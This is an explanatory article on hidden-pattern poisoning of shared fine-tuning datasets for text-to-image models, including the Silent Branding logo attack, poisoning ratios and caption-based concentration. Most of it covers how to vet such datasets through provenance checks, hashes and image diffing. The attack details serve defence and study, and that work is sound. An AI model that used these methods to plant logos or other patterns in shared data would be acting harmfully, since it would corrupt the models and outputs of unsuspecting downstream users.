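# Detecting hidden visual patterns in shared fine-tuning data for text-to-image models

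## How text-to-image models are fine-tuned on shared data

A text-to-image model is a neural network that generates an image from a written description, called a prompt. Companies and research groups train these models on hundreds of millions of captioned images. Other people then fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of images, to improve the model's general quality or teach it a style or subject. Many of these people use sets that strangers posted online, which may contain hidden patterns. For example, someone can add a small logo to many images before sharing them. Each image can still look normal, but a model fine-tuned on the set may draw the logo even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Detecting such a pattern requires knowing how training uses images and their captions, and what kinds of sets people share.

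### What a model learns from an image and its caption

Text-to-image models fine-tuned on shared data are mostly diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In training, a program adds random noise to an image and has the network predict that noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps. Stable Diffusion and its larger successor SDXL, two widely used open models, do both on a compressed version of the image (the "latent") because that takes far less computation.

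Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, define the quantity that training makes small, the loss. In slightly different symbols it is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon,t}\,\| \hat{\epsilon} - \epsilon \|^2, \qquad \hat{\epsilon} = f_\theta(z_t, t, c), \qquad z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $z$ is the latent that an encoder makes from it, and the noise $\epsilon$ is a set of random numbers from a normal distribution. The program draws the time $t$ at random between 0 and a maximum $T$. A preset schedule gives the coefficients $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ for each $t$, which set how much noise is added, so the latent $z_t$ ranges from nearly intact at small $t$ to nearly all noise at large $t$. A text encoder turns the image's caption into a list of numbers, $c$. The network $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$ that training adjusts, predicts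 the noise $\hat{\epsilon}$. The double bars measure the distance between the true and predicted noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, noise and times.

The caption enters this formula only as an extra input to the network. If heavy noise has nearly erased a picture of a red bus, the noisy latent alone could match many different pictures. The words "a red bus" narrow the possibilities, so a network that uses them predicts the noise better and gets a lower loss. Over many pairs, the network learns to connect words with shapes and colours, which is why a prompt can later steer what it generates.

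The loss covers the whole image, including parts the caption doesn't describe. If a caption mentions a bus but not the bicycle leaning against a wall behind it, the network still has to predict the noise over the bicycle, and an error there adds as much to the loss as an equal error over the bus.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and DreamBooth

The most direct way to fine-tune a model is to train it on the new images with the same loss, updating every weight in the network. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, that means updating 860 million weights, and newer models are larger. This produces a new file as big as the original.

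Most hobbyists instead use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. For a layer with an $m \times n$ weight matrix $W$, LoRA freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ ($m \times r$) and $A$ ($r \times n$), where $r$ is much smaller than $m$ or $n$. The adapted layer then uses $W + s\,BA$. The user chooses the strength $s$ when generating images, usually between 0 (no effect) and 1. For a 1,000 by 1,000 layer with $r = 8$, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains a million. The finished add-on is often between 2 and 200 megabytes, small enough to post, download and combine with others. LoRA still uses the same loss as full fine-tuning, so it can pick up the same things from the training images, including unwanted ones.

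DreamBooth, a method from 2023, teaches a model one particular subject from a handful of pictures. The user captions each picture with an invented word and an ordinary noun, such as "a [new word] backpack", so that the model learns to associate the word with that particular backpack. With so few pictures, the model may lose its ability to generate other backpacks. DreamBooth therefore also computes the loss on ordinary pictures of backpacks and adds it, multiplied by a coefficient, to the first loss. DreamBooth can train all of the model's weights or only a LoRA, and people use it for artistic styles as well as objects.

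Fine-tuning on other people's images has two common uses. The first is to raise a model's general quality with a large set of good pictures, which developers already do themselves as a second stage after training on huge web collections. *Fine-T2I* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what outsiders can gain from it. The team fine-tuned SDXL with LoRA and fine-tuned all of LlamaGen, a model that builds an image piece by piece instead of using diffusion. On 500 prompts from a public leaderboard, human judges preferred the fine-tuned LlamaGen to the original for visual quality in 80.7% of comparisons, and for faithfulness to the prompt in 65.3%. SDXL's score rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on GenEval, an automatic test of whether the requested objects, counts, colours and positions appear. These results come from the dataset's creators, but the effect on LlamaGen is large enough that someone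 with a weak open model would have good reason to want such data.

The other use is to learn a style from a few dozen images. Each image then has far more influence, since a single image in a set of 78 makes up 1.3% of the fine-tuning data. A person can also look through a set this small in a few minutes, whereas six million images, at one second each, would take about ten weeks of continuous viewing.

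### Why people share image sets, and which ones

A high-quality image for fine-tuning often costs more than $10, according to Ma and colleagues, who cite a stock-photo agency. At $10 each, 3,000 images cost $30,000. The licences for such images usually forbid sharing them. Many companies now release the weights of strong image models but rarely the images used to fine-tune them, so an outsider can get the model for free and still lack the data to improve it.

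Preparing free images also takes a lot of computing. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) reports using about 175,000 hours of graphics-processor time over several months to prepare a dataset assembled entirely from existing open sources and the output of open models. About 79% of that time went into writing new captions with vision-language models (models that read images and text together), because richer captions produce better image models. Few hobbyists could repeat this work, but they can download the result.

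Shared fine-tuning datasets vary enormously in size and documentation. A small example is *1920 raider waite tarot public domain*, a scanned deck of 78 tarot cards hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. Every caption begins with "a trtcrd of" and then describes the card. "Trtcrd" is an invented word that will call up the style. The page has no dataset card, the document in which an uploader would normally explain where the images came from. It links to a model called flux-tarot-v1, whose counter shows 14.9 thousand, apparently downloads, so even a small, undocumented dataset can evidently reach many people through a model.

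The Midjourney-v6 set is much larger, with about 300,000 prompts and four images for each, or 1.2 million images, by Jang and colleagues' count. They used both this set and the tarot deck to show that a logo hidden in training images can surface in a model's output. The commercial generator Midjourney made the images. According to the set's Hugging Face page, *midjourney v6*, they came through a subnetwork of Bittensor, a decentralized computing network, and were "sourced from an API". The page's table holds links to images on an outside storage service, next to prompts such as "A man in a wooden table" and "A pizza of some pizza in front of a red bus". With captions like these, a mismatch between text and picture is not a sign of tampering. Cortex Foundation offers the set, *midjourney-v6*, under the permissive MIT licence, and Hugging Face counted 81 downloads in one month.

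Fine-T2I, which Ma and colleagues released in February 2026, has just over 6.3 million image-caption pairs and takes up about two terabytes. Only 168,424 of the images are photographs, taken from the free photo sites Pexels, Pixabay and Unsplash. Two open image models, Z-Image and FLUX2, generated the other 6,145,693. All the pairs passed automatic filters for quality and safety.

MONET, from May 2026, is larger still, with 103.8 million pairs that the company Jasper selected from 2.9 billion. Jasper intended it for training models from scratch rather than fine-tuning them, but its open Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone extract a smaller set. It also comes with embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar images close together. About 46 million of its images come from LAION, an older collection of links taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Around 13% of MONET's images are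 synthetic.

Three of these four sets consist wholly or partly of images generated by other models, and the largest is a selection from earlier shared collections. The person who posts a set often did not make the images and may know little about their history.

The number of such sets is hard to estimate. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 500,000 public datasets and 13 million users on its site in 2025, and observed that users increasingly make their own fine-tuned models and adapters instead of only downloading finished ones. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* gives 711,000 datasets for January 2026 and one million for August. At the start of December, 杨's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026) repeated the figure of one million from the site's own autumn report, alongside a count of more than three million public models. The dataset totals include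 every kind of data, such as text and robot recordings, so they give only an upper limit on the number of image sets.

Chen and colleagues cite a figure of 868,069 LoRAs trained per month on Civitai, a site where people train and share image models. The figure comes from a case study by Runpod, a company that sells computing time, and is best read as an order of magnitude because the period it refers to is unclear. Many of these LoRAs were probably never shared. On LibLib, a similar site, Chen and colleagues found 261 new LoRA uploads for Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone in one month of 2025. The most popular LoRAs on such sites have been downloaded hundreds of thousands or even millions of times.

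### Poisoning, and who checks the images

Data poisoning means changing training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need access to the model or to the computer that trains it. Here the change is an injected pattern, which is a logo, symbol or fainter signal that the attacker adds to some of the images. The poisoning ratio is the share of training images that carry the pattern. If 39 of the 78 tarot cards had a small emblem worked into the scenery, the ratio would be 50%. The measured strength of an attack and the success of many checks depend on this ratio, which the attacker knows and the person vetting the set does not.

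Many poisoning attacks rely on a trigger, a word or phrase in the prompt that sets off the planted behaviour. In Nightshade, an attack that Jang and colleagues discuss, the trigger is the word "dog", and a model trained on the altered images draws cats when someone asks for a dog. Trigger-free poisoning takes effect under ordinary prompts, without any special word. The attacker can also leave every caption unchanged, so checking the captions for odd words will not expose it.

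Civitai users also use the term "trigger words", but for the harmless invented words, like "trtcrd", that call up the style or character a LoRA was made for. Someone vetting the tarot set should expect to find "trtcrd" in all 78 captions and not treat it as suspicious. From here on, "trigger" always means one that an attacker planted.

Poisoning is feasible because sharing divides up the work. The uploader decides what is in the images and captions, and the downloader trains on a private machine, where no one else sees the data or the first odd outputs. The data passes through a hosting site, but the pages for the datasets above show that no one has committed to checking much. On the Midjourney-v6 page, the Cortex Foundation declines responsibility for copyright problems and urges users to verify the images themselves. The page also has an automatic "data sourcing report", but it covers whether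 creators have opted their work in or out of AI training and would not reveal a logo in every image.

Publishing the finished model does not lead to a closer inspection either. Model-sharing sites use automatic scanners and human moderators to review uploads, but Chen and colleagues found that for LoRAs they check the preview images, which the uploader picks. Users choose models by their previews, descriptions and ratings. Someone who fine-tunes on a poisoned dataset without noticing the hidden pattern can therefore share the model in good faith, with attractive samples that happen not to show the pattern.

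## How a pattern that no caption mentions enters a model's images

If a single training photograph of a bus has a bicycle in the background that the caption doesn't mention, the bicycle barely affects the finished model. If the same uncaptioned bicycle appears in half of the photographs, the model will start to draw it even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. A hidden logo gets into a model's output in the same way.

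### What training does with an unnamed object

A fine-tuning set might contain 1,000 photographs of dogs, kitchens, streets and so on, half of which have a small blue star on some surface, such as a collar or a shop sign. No caption mentions the star. Under heavy noise, a photograph's latent holds almost no trace of anything that small. The caption gives no clue either, because pictures with and without the star have the same sorts of captions. The model can then improve its prediction of the star only by learning how common stars are in the set.

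This follows from the loss being a squared error. Its average is smallest when the prediction equals the mean of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. Write $p$ for the probability that the picture behind a noisy latent $z_t$ with caption $c$ contains the star. The ideal prediction is then

$$f^*(z_t,t,c) = p\,\epsilon_{\text{star}} + (1-p)\,\epsilon_{\text{plain}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{star}}$ is the average noise if the picture has a star, and $\epsilon_{\text{plain}}$ the average if it has none. Under heavy noise, $p$ is simply the share of pictures with this kind of caption that contain the star. Since the stars are spread evenly over the set, that share is 50% for dogs, for kitchens and for everything else. The network therefore learns to make the same allowance for a star under every caption.

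Generation reverses this process. The first predictions, made from pure noise, contain a blurred trace of a star. As the picture clears, chance details of the starting noise determine whether the star appears. If something faintly star-shaped forms on a dog's collar, $p$ rises for that latent, the next prediction contains more of the star, and a few steps later the star is complete. Otherwise, $p$ falls and the collar stays plain. A perfectly trained model would put the star in half of its pictures, whatever the prompt.

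If the captions mention a hat whenever someone wears one, $p$ for a hat is close to 1 when the word is present and close to 0 when it isn't, so the model draws hats mostly when the prompt asks for them. No caption word refers to the star, so a user can't get rid of it by leaving a word out of the prompt.

Jang and colleagues tested this idea with a toy before they turned to logos. They fine-tuned SDXL on images that contained the toy, with captions that never mentioned it, and the model then drew the toy when given plain prompts. A toy is a fairly large object, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how small or rare a pattern can be and still have this effect.

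A pattern should usually appear less often in the model's output than in the fine-tuning data. A short run on a few thousand images moves the model's weights only part of the way toward fitting the data. Some prompts also describe scenes with no place for the pattern. For example, a star can be printed on a mug, but there is nowhere to put one in a picture of open sea.

The model learns both the pattern's shape and how it fits into the picture. When Jang and colleagues pasted a logo onto training images at random places, the trained model drew it prominently, much like a watermark. When they blended logos into the scene instead, the model drew them on objects, like printed logos. So if a model's output already looks wrong, the form of the unexpected mark is a fair guide to what the training images contain.

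The pattern also has to recur in much the same form. Nightshade, an attack that makes a model draw cats for the word "dog", adds faint noise to many different dog pictures so that the network processes them all like one fixed picture of a cat. Jang and colleagues concluded that such a method couldn't plant a logo. With a single target picture, the model repeats that cat even if the prompt asks for a dog playing in a pool. When the targets were many different cats, the ordinary content of the images outweighed the added noise and the effect faded. This makes vetting a dataset somewhat easier, because an attacker who wants a particular logo in the output has to put that logo, recognizably the same each time, into many images.

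### The same effect without an attacker

A pattern can enter a model's images without anyone planning it. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, for copyright and trade mark infringement. The High Court in London found limited trade mark infringement because watermarks had appeared in the output of certain versions of the model, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of the judgment. A watermark is a nearly perfect example of an uncaptioned pattern because it looks the same on every photograph and the caption describes the photograph underneath.

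Ordinary objects in small training sets can enter a model's images in the same way. *ReVersion* (2023) presents a method for teaching a model a relation between two things, such as one being inside the other, from a few example pictures. For comparison, the paper also trained DreamBooth on its examples, and both objects and textures carried over into the new pictures. A basket from the examples kept appearing, and a rabbit requested in a prompt had the stripes of a cat in the training images.

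*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports a similar leak from one kind of prompt to another. The researchers fine-tuned a model on product pictures in which the same backgrounds, or templates, recur behind many items. They then asked it for a tea cup, which was not the category they were studying. Every picture had a background that either mixed the known coffee-mug templates or matched them in colour and texture. The cups had shapes that were absent from the training set, so the model wasn't replaying whole images. A background that appears under two prompts is not always a leak, however. One appeared under both "Canvas Wall Art Print" and "Wall Tapestry" because the training data used it for both.

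A tea cup is close to a coffee mug, so that case is weaker evidence that a pattern can appear whatever the prompt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence in *DIAGNOSIS*, where they planted a pattern on purpose so that artists could find out whether someone had trained a model on their work without permission. The artist warps the images before publishing them, too slightly for most people to notice. If a suspect model's output shows the same warp, the model was probably trained on those images.

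They distinguish this from the better-known kind of memorization, in which a model reproduces a whole training image. What they plant is one element that many images share, and they define its strength as

$$\alpha = P\big(M(\eta(i)) \in O_S\big)$$

where $i$ is a prompt, $M$ is the model, $O_S$ is the set of all images that carry the planted signal $S$, and $\eta$ is some change to the prompt. If $\eta$ adds a special word, $\alpha$ measures how often the signal appears when that word is present, and Wang and colleagues call the effect "trigger-conditioned". If $\eta$ leaves the prompt as it is, they call it "unconditional", which is the counterpart of trigger-free poisoning.

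The detection method distinguished models trained on warped images from models that weren't with 100% accuracy in a range of settings. These included two versions of Stable Diffusion and a different type of image model, trained with methods that included LoRA, DreamBooth and standard training. The effect therefore isn't limited to one model or one way of fine-tuning. The method uses many outputs to classify each model, so its accuracy doesn't mean that every output carried the warp.

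### Silent Branding and how its success was measured

Jang and colleagues turned the effect into an attack called Silent Branding. An automated program finds a place in each image where a logo could plausibly appear, redraws that small area to include the logo, and matches the logo to the picture's style. It leaves the captions unchanged. In the team's tests, human viewers had trouble telling the altered images from the originals.

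Their main test used eight logos that they had invented with an image generator, partly because human viewers would have recognized a famous brand more easily. Invented logos also make the results much easier to interpret. SDXL sometimes draws an apple-shaped logo on a laptop because its original training data contained thousands of them. The invented logos weren't in that data, so if one appears after fine-tuning, it almost certainly came from the fine-tuning data. The researchers also tested real logos, including those of Meta and NVIDIA.

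The main measure is the logo inclusion rate, the share of a model's generated images in which the target logo is detected. For each measurement, the team generated 100 images from prompts that were not in the training set and did not contain the word "logo". One program marked every region that might be a logo, and a second compared the embedding of each region with embeddings of the target logo. An image counted if any region was similar enough. They measured the rate after 20 epochs (complete passes through the training images) for the Midjourney set and after 50 for the much smaller tarot set.

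To check the detector, people and GPT-4o, a vision-language model, compared the images it had flagged with the logo. Both agreed with the detector in 85% of cases, so a reported rate of 45% might be closer to 38% by human judgement. The check covered only flagged images, though, so the detector may also have missed some logos, and counting those would raise the figure.

A second measure, the first-attack epoch, is the first epoch after which at least one of four generated images contains a detectable logo. The team generated four images after every epoch. For the Midjourney set, they used the prompt "A backpack on sunny hill, 4K, high quality", which gives the model an obvious place for a logo. Because four images is a small sample, the first-attack epoch can easily come later than the point when the model begins to learn the pattern, and it can differ by chance between two identical runs.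 For example, if a model draws the logo in 10% of its images, at least one of four will contain it only about a third of the time ($1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$).

For SDXL fine-tuned on 3,000 images from the Midjourney set, the logo inclusion rate was 10.5% when a quarter of the images carried the logo, 25.6% when half did and 45.0% when all did. (These are presumably averages over several logos, since a single batch of 100 images can only give whole percentages.) The rates in the output were 0.42, 0.51 and 0.45 times the rates in the data. This fits the account above rather well, since the output rate rises roughly in proportion to the rate in the data.

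Part of that margin must come from the prompts, since few of them describe scenes that would normally include a logo. One was "A giraffe standing very still near a bench", and others were for pictures of skiers or a slice of cake. Someone who mostly generates pictures of clothing or packaging could well see the logo at a higher rate than these averages.

The attack also worked on the tarot deck, although the term "trigger-free" needs qualifying here. The deck's invented style word appears in every caption and in every prompt from a user who wants that style, so the network learns the logo as part of the style, along with the line drawing and the colours. People who download the style can't prompt for it without also getting the logo.

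Jang and colleagues also tried the attack on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on FLUX, a newer and larger model. The sample pictures from the poisoned FLUX contain the invented logos even when the prompts don't mention one, so using a better underlying model doesn't prevent the attack. A model that learns more readily from its training images should also pick up unwanted details more readily, although these experiments don't test that.

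The attack also doesn't show up in the usual quality scores. The CLIP score uses CLIP, a network that embeds both images and text, to measure how closely a generated picture matches its prompt. The models trained on clean and poisoned data had almost identical scores, 0.314 and 0.313 respectively. This is unsurprising, because a picture of a backpack with a small logo is still a good picture of a backpack. Someone who fine-tunes a model and checks only such scores would conclude that the training had gone well.

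### What the 3,000 images leave out

These inclusion rates come from favourable conditions. Jang and colleagues drew 10,000 images at random from the Midjourney set's 1.2 million and favoured those with the highest entropy, a measure of visual complexity, where a small addition is harder to notice. They also dropped images in which the logo repeatedly looked wrong. Smooth, even scenes such as snowfields were typical of these.

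In an ordinary dataset, an attacker who wants every image to look natural probably can't reach a poisoning ratio of 100%, because a logo won't look natural in some of them. The 45.0% result is best read as an upper limit for this method, and the results with a quarter or half of the images poisoned better reflect a dataset someone might download.

The number of images an attacker has to alter also depends on the size of the set. Poisoning 3,000 images in a set of 1.2 million gives a ratio of 0.25%, while the lowest ratio in the trigger-free results is 25%, a hundred times higher. If the output rate stayed at about half of the data rate, the logo would appear in roughly one generated picture in 800, which would be of little use to an advertiser. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the measurements, so the effect could be larger. But it suggests that an attacker who wants a trigger-free logo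 in a very large set has to alter a large number of images, which leaves a lot of evidence in the data.

The number of training passes also differs. The Midjourney experiment trained the network on each image 20 times. People who fine-tune on millions of images can rarely make that many passes, while those who train a style on a few dozen images often make more. Small style sets are therefore more dangerous, both because each image carries more weight and because training often repeats it more times.

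### Why a few images can be enough

An attacker who doesn't need the pattern to appear for every prompt can alter far fewer images. In a variant of Silent Branding, Jang and colleagues added the logo only to images whose captions contained certain common words. With 5% of the training images altered, the logo inclusion rate was between 45% and 49%.

The reason lies in the $p$ of the ideal prediction, which depends on the caption. Suppose that a set has 3,000 images, 150 of which carry the logo, and that 200 of the captions contain the word "shirt". If the 150 images are spread evenly over the set, about 10 of them fall among the shirts, and $p$ is 5% there as it is everywhere else. If all 150 are pictures of shirts, $p$ for a shirt is 75%, and for the other 2,800 images it is zero. In general, if a share $r$ of the whole set carries the pattern and all of it falls within a group that makes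 up a share $g$ of the captions, then

$$p_{\text{group}} = \frac{r}{g}$$

as long as $r$ is no larger than $g$. The network learns from the ratio within the group, while a person who looks at random images from the whole set meets the much lower overall ratio.

The measured results fit this. A rate of 45 to 49% at a 5% ratio is about what the trigger-free attack achieved when every image carried the logo, as we would expect if nearly all the images with the chosen words had been altered. Those words are technically triggers, but for the victim the attack differs little in practice from a trigger-free one, because innocent users will type everyday words in their prompts, whereas they would never type a made-up one. A check for odd words in the captions will also miss everyday words.

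Wang and colleagues saw the same contrast with their warped images. When the captions of the altered images included a special word, the signal worked with only 2.0% of the images altered. Without the word, it failed unless a larger share was altered. Their signal is nothing like a logo and their work wasn't about advertising, so this is good independent support for the general rule.

In *What's Pulling the Strings?*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 125 pictures with clear Pepsi branding, captioned them with a program and changed "pepsi cola" to "cola" wherever it appeared in the captions. They duplicated the pictures to make 500, added them to 100,000 ordinary captioned images and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the mixture. The branded pictures made up only 0.5% of the training set.

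After one or two epochs, the model still produced plain cola. From the third epoch on, most of its cola pictures had something like a Pepsi logo, though usually a poor one. The team then counted only logos that a person would recognize at once as Pepsi's. These appeared in 3.4% of the generated pictures after epoch 4, 29.0% after epoch 6 and 54.8% after epoch 10. By then, training had used each of the 125 pictures in the dataset 40 times.

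The original model is a reasonable control. Chang and colleagues had earlier asked the unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a girl drinking a can of cola, and none of the 160 pictures had a clear brand logo. A model fine-tuned on the same 100,000 images without the Pepsi pictures would have been a better control, because a few of those images may also show branded cola. But those few are very unlikely to account for a rise from zero to more than half.

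These results all concern prompts for cola. The experiment doesn't show that 500 pictures in 100,000 could put a Pepsi logo on a backpack or a bus, and the account above suggests they wouldn't. Few of the 100,000 ordinary captions are likely to mention cola, so the branded pictures probably made up most of the pictures whose captions did. The experiment adds evidence from a second team, with a different model and a real brand. It also shows that an attacker can use unaltered photographs from a web search, with true captions that leave out the brand name.

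### A later test that found almost no logos

One published comparison seems to show the opposite. In *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*, Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026) compared their own attack, CuePoison, with Silent Branding as a baseline. They tested four well-known logos (Apple, Mercedes-Benz, Chanel and McDonald's) and two patterns of their own, a flower and Mount Fuji. Of these six, the model they trained with Silent Branding produced only the Apple and McDonald's logos, both at low rates. They explain these two exceptions by saying that the model sometimes draws such famous logos anyway, which would mean that the poisoning had no effect.

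That explanation is plausible. Sun and colleagues worked with a version of FLUX, and when Chang and colleagues prompted an unpoisoned FLUX for a girl holding a laptop, 24.4% of the pictures had a clear brand logo. For cola, 59.4% did. Nearly all the models in their survey drew some Apple logos on laptops. Anyone who tests for a famous logo therefore needs to know how often the clean model draws it. Using an invented logo avoids this problem.

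The zeros are harder to explain because Jang and colleagues also got FLUX to produce invented logos. CuePoison, however, aims for logos that are almost invisible. The attacker trains a model to leave a very faint logo in the background of its pictures, then waits for users to pass those pictures to an image editor such as Gemini. If a user asks the editor to add a car, the faint logo may lead it to add a car of that brand. On average, CuePoison got its logo into 84.17% of the generated pictures, and the full attack succeeded in 48.13%.

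Sun and colleagues make such marks by shifting the colour values within the logo's shape by a small fixed amount. They report that after ordinary fine-tuning, the model either fails to reproduce the mark or exaggerates it into a visible, unnatural object. The first outcome occurs because a slight colour change over a small area adds very little to the squared error, so reproducing it barely reduces the loss. CuePoison gets around these problems with a special training procedure. An attacker who trains the model and gives it away can use this procedure, but someone who only uploads images can't, because they don't control how a stranger will train on them.

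The warping in Wang and colleagues' images is nearly invisible too, yet a model learns it through ordinary training. The difference is probably that a warp shifts edges and textures across the whole picture, whereas a faint logo changes the colour of one patch. A model can probably learn a pattern that is either faint or small, but it is much less likely to learn one that is both.

If the baseline was trained on marks as faint as CuePoison's own, its failure is weak evidence about Silent Branding, whose logos are small but plainly visible once a person knows where to look. If it was trained on visible, blended logos at a high ratio, the result would be a real failure to reproduce the attack. Either is possible, because CuePoison doesn't report the baseline's poisoning ratio, its number of epochs, or how visible the logos in the training images were. A low ratio alone could explain the failure.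 If 5% of the training images had logos, spread evenly, and logos appeared in outputs about half as often as in the data, only 2 or 3 pictures out of 100 would be expected to show one.

The two results most likely don't conflict, because they seem to concern different kinds of pattern. Still, the comparison calls for some caution about the exact inclusion rates in Silent Branding, which so far come from one team's experiments. The Pepsi pictures, the warped images and Getty's watermarks give much wider support to the broader claim that a model will draw a recurring mark its captions never name.

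## Checking where a dataset came from

Before opening any images, a person vetting a dataset can find out who uploaded it, whether the files have changed since, and whether it was copied from an older dataset. The older version is the most useful thing to find, because subtracting an original image from its altered copy shows where a logo was added, even if the logo looks natural. Silent Branding altered images from two public datasets, so anyone with the originals can locate its logos this way.

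### What a dataset's page can establish

A dataset on Hugging Face has a page that lists its files and their history. For example, the page for GuardrailsAI's text dataset *content-moderation* shows one contributor and three commits (saved sets of changes). It also shows the latest commit's ID with a "verified" mark beside it, and the age of each file.

The contributor's name shows which account uploaded the files. A known laboratory, or someone who has maintained datasets for years, has a reputation to lose and can answer questions. But even an honest uploader may have passed on a dataset that someone else had altered. The "verified" mark means the commit has a valid digital signature, which makes it hard for an outsider to pose as the uploader. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* recommends relying on trusted users and signed commits when loading models in pickle, a file format that can run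 harmful code. A signature is less useful for images, since an attacker can sign a poisoned upload too.

The version history is most informative when it shows an unexpected change, such as a later commit that replaced thousands of images without explanation. If the earlier version is still available, it can serve as the original for a comparison. A history with a single upload rules out only tampering after that upload, because an attacker can alter the images beforehand. Recording the commit ID is still useful because it helps someone train on the same version they vetted.

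A file hash is a short string computed from a file's bytes. With a modern hash such as SHA-256, changing one pixel changes the string, and no one knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a file's hash matches the one its creator published, the file is the one the creator released, including any logo the creator put there. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because saving an image again or packing the same images into a different archive also changes the hash. In that case, it is better to unpack both sets and compare the images.

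A dataset's licence sets out what people may do with the images and doesn't describe what is in them. A permissive licence allows anyone to change a dataset and share it again, so altered copies are normal. Many licences require credit to the source, and that credit can lead back to an older copy. Otherwise, the upstream source is whatever the uploader wrote on the dataset card. A careful person will check this by looking for the named source and comparing the number of images, their sizes and their captions. Sometimes the images can't be traced back far, as with the Midjourney-v6 page, which lists only an API as their source.

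### Comparing the set with an original

The first step is to match each image with its original. The Silent Branding program leaves captions unchanged, so matching captions is often enough. If someone has rewritten the captions, comparing image embeddings can work instead. Jang and colleagues found that the CLIP embeddings of their altered images had an average similarity to the originals of 0.970 for the Midjourney set and 0.967 for the tarot deck, where identical images score 1. They cited this as evidence that the changes were hard to notice, but such high similarity also makes the originals easy to find.

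The next step is to bring both images to the same size and subtract one from the other, pixel by pixel. Untouched areas come out nearly black, and a redrawn area shows up as a bright patch. A common measure of the overall gap is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here 255 is the largest value a pixel can take in each colour, and MSE is the average squared difference between the two images' pixel values. A higher PSNR means a closer match. Re-saving a photograph at good quality usually gives a PSNR between 30 and 50.

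The altered Midjourney images had an average PSNR of 24.8, and the tarot cards 21.2. These values correspond to a typical change of about 15 levels out of 255 for Midjourney and 22 for tarot, compared with 8 levels at a PSNR of 30. These are averages over whole pictures, but the program redraws only a small area. If all of the change in a Midjourney image fell within 5% of the picture, the typical change there would be about 66 levels, a quarter of the full range. Some of the change probably lies elsewhere, because an editing program that works on latents also slightly changes fine detail across the whole picture. An edit of this size should still be easy to see when the image is compared with the original.

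Jang and colleagues used this comparison, measured by PSNR, to show that their method changes an image less than pasting a logo at random, which scored 20.6 for Midjourney and 18.7 for tarot. They didn't test the comparison as a way to catch their attack. Blending makes a logo much harder to notice in a single image but raises PSNR by only a few points.

Comparing a random sample of images is usually enough. If a quarter of the set carries the pattern, a sample of 20 contains at least one altered image about 99.7% of the time ($1 - 0.75^{20}$). At a poisoning ratio of 5%, a sample of 60 does so about 95% of the time. Viewing the bright patches side by side then shows whether they share a symbol. A single patch could be a harmless repair, but the same symbol in several patches is hard to explain innocently.

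Two copies of an image often differ for innocent reasons, because people crop images, enlarge them, correct their colours and remove watermarks before sharing them. These changes tend to affect the whole picture or the same corner of every picture, while a logo blended into the scenery appears in a different place in each image. Comparing two copies also can't show which came first. Upload dates help settle that, though a third copy from an unrelated source is more useful.

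Sometimes there is no earlier copy to compare with, because the uploader took the photographs personally or the older set has disappeared from the web. If the attacker published the images first, every copy will match the poisoned original. A partial comparison may still be possible. The tarot deck is in the public domain, so other scans exist, and although they won't line up pixel for pixel, a person can compare 78 cards by eye. Fine-T2I took 117,389 photographs from Pexels and smaller numbers from Pixabay and Unsplash, where anyone can look for the originals. Its six million synthetic images have no originals outside the dataset, so they can't be checked this way.

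### Datasets that consist of web links

Some datasets contain only links and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. The pictures can change while the list of links stays the same. When a domain name expires, whoever buys it can put new pictures at the old addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets of this kind.

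In LAION-400M, 0.01% of the dataset is about 40,000 images. That share is probably too small to make a model draw a logo under every prompt, but it could be enough to make the logo appear in prompts about a narrow subject.

Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a hash with each link, so that a download program can reject any picture that has changed. Several maintainers have since done so, and img2dataset, a popular download program, now has an option to check the hashes. Strict checking also discards harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Datasets that include the image files, such as Fine-T2I, avoid this problem.

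The Midjourney-v6 set keeps its images on an outside storage service, so its commit history on Hugging Face covers the links and captions but not the pictures. Whoever controls the storage could replace any number of the 1.2 million images without creating a new commit. Anyone with enough disk space can guard against this by downloading the images once, recording their hashes, and then vetting and training on that copy.

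Open datasets are also hard to clean when no central authority hosts the actual data, according to Stanford's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The same would be true of a dataset with hidden logos, because its publisher could correct the list but not the copies that people had already downloaded.

### Images that another model generated

Synthetic images can carry a pattern that no one added to them individually. Jang and colleagues generated pictures with a model poisoned to draw a logo, using Midjourney-v6 prompts that didn't contain the word "logo", then fine-tuned a second model on all the results. The second model also drew the logo, which carried over more strongly the more often it appeared in the first model's pictures. When about half of those pictures had the logo, the effect was comparable to poisoning a dataset directly at 50%.

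The logo probably becomes rarer as it passes from model to model. In the main experiments, models drew the logo about half as often as it appeared in their training images. If that ratio holds at each step, a fully poisoned dataset would put the logo in about half of the first model's pictures, a quarter of the second's and an eighth of the third's. This is extrapolation, but it suggests that the danger is greatest for the first model.

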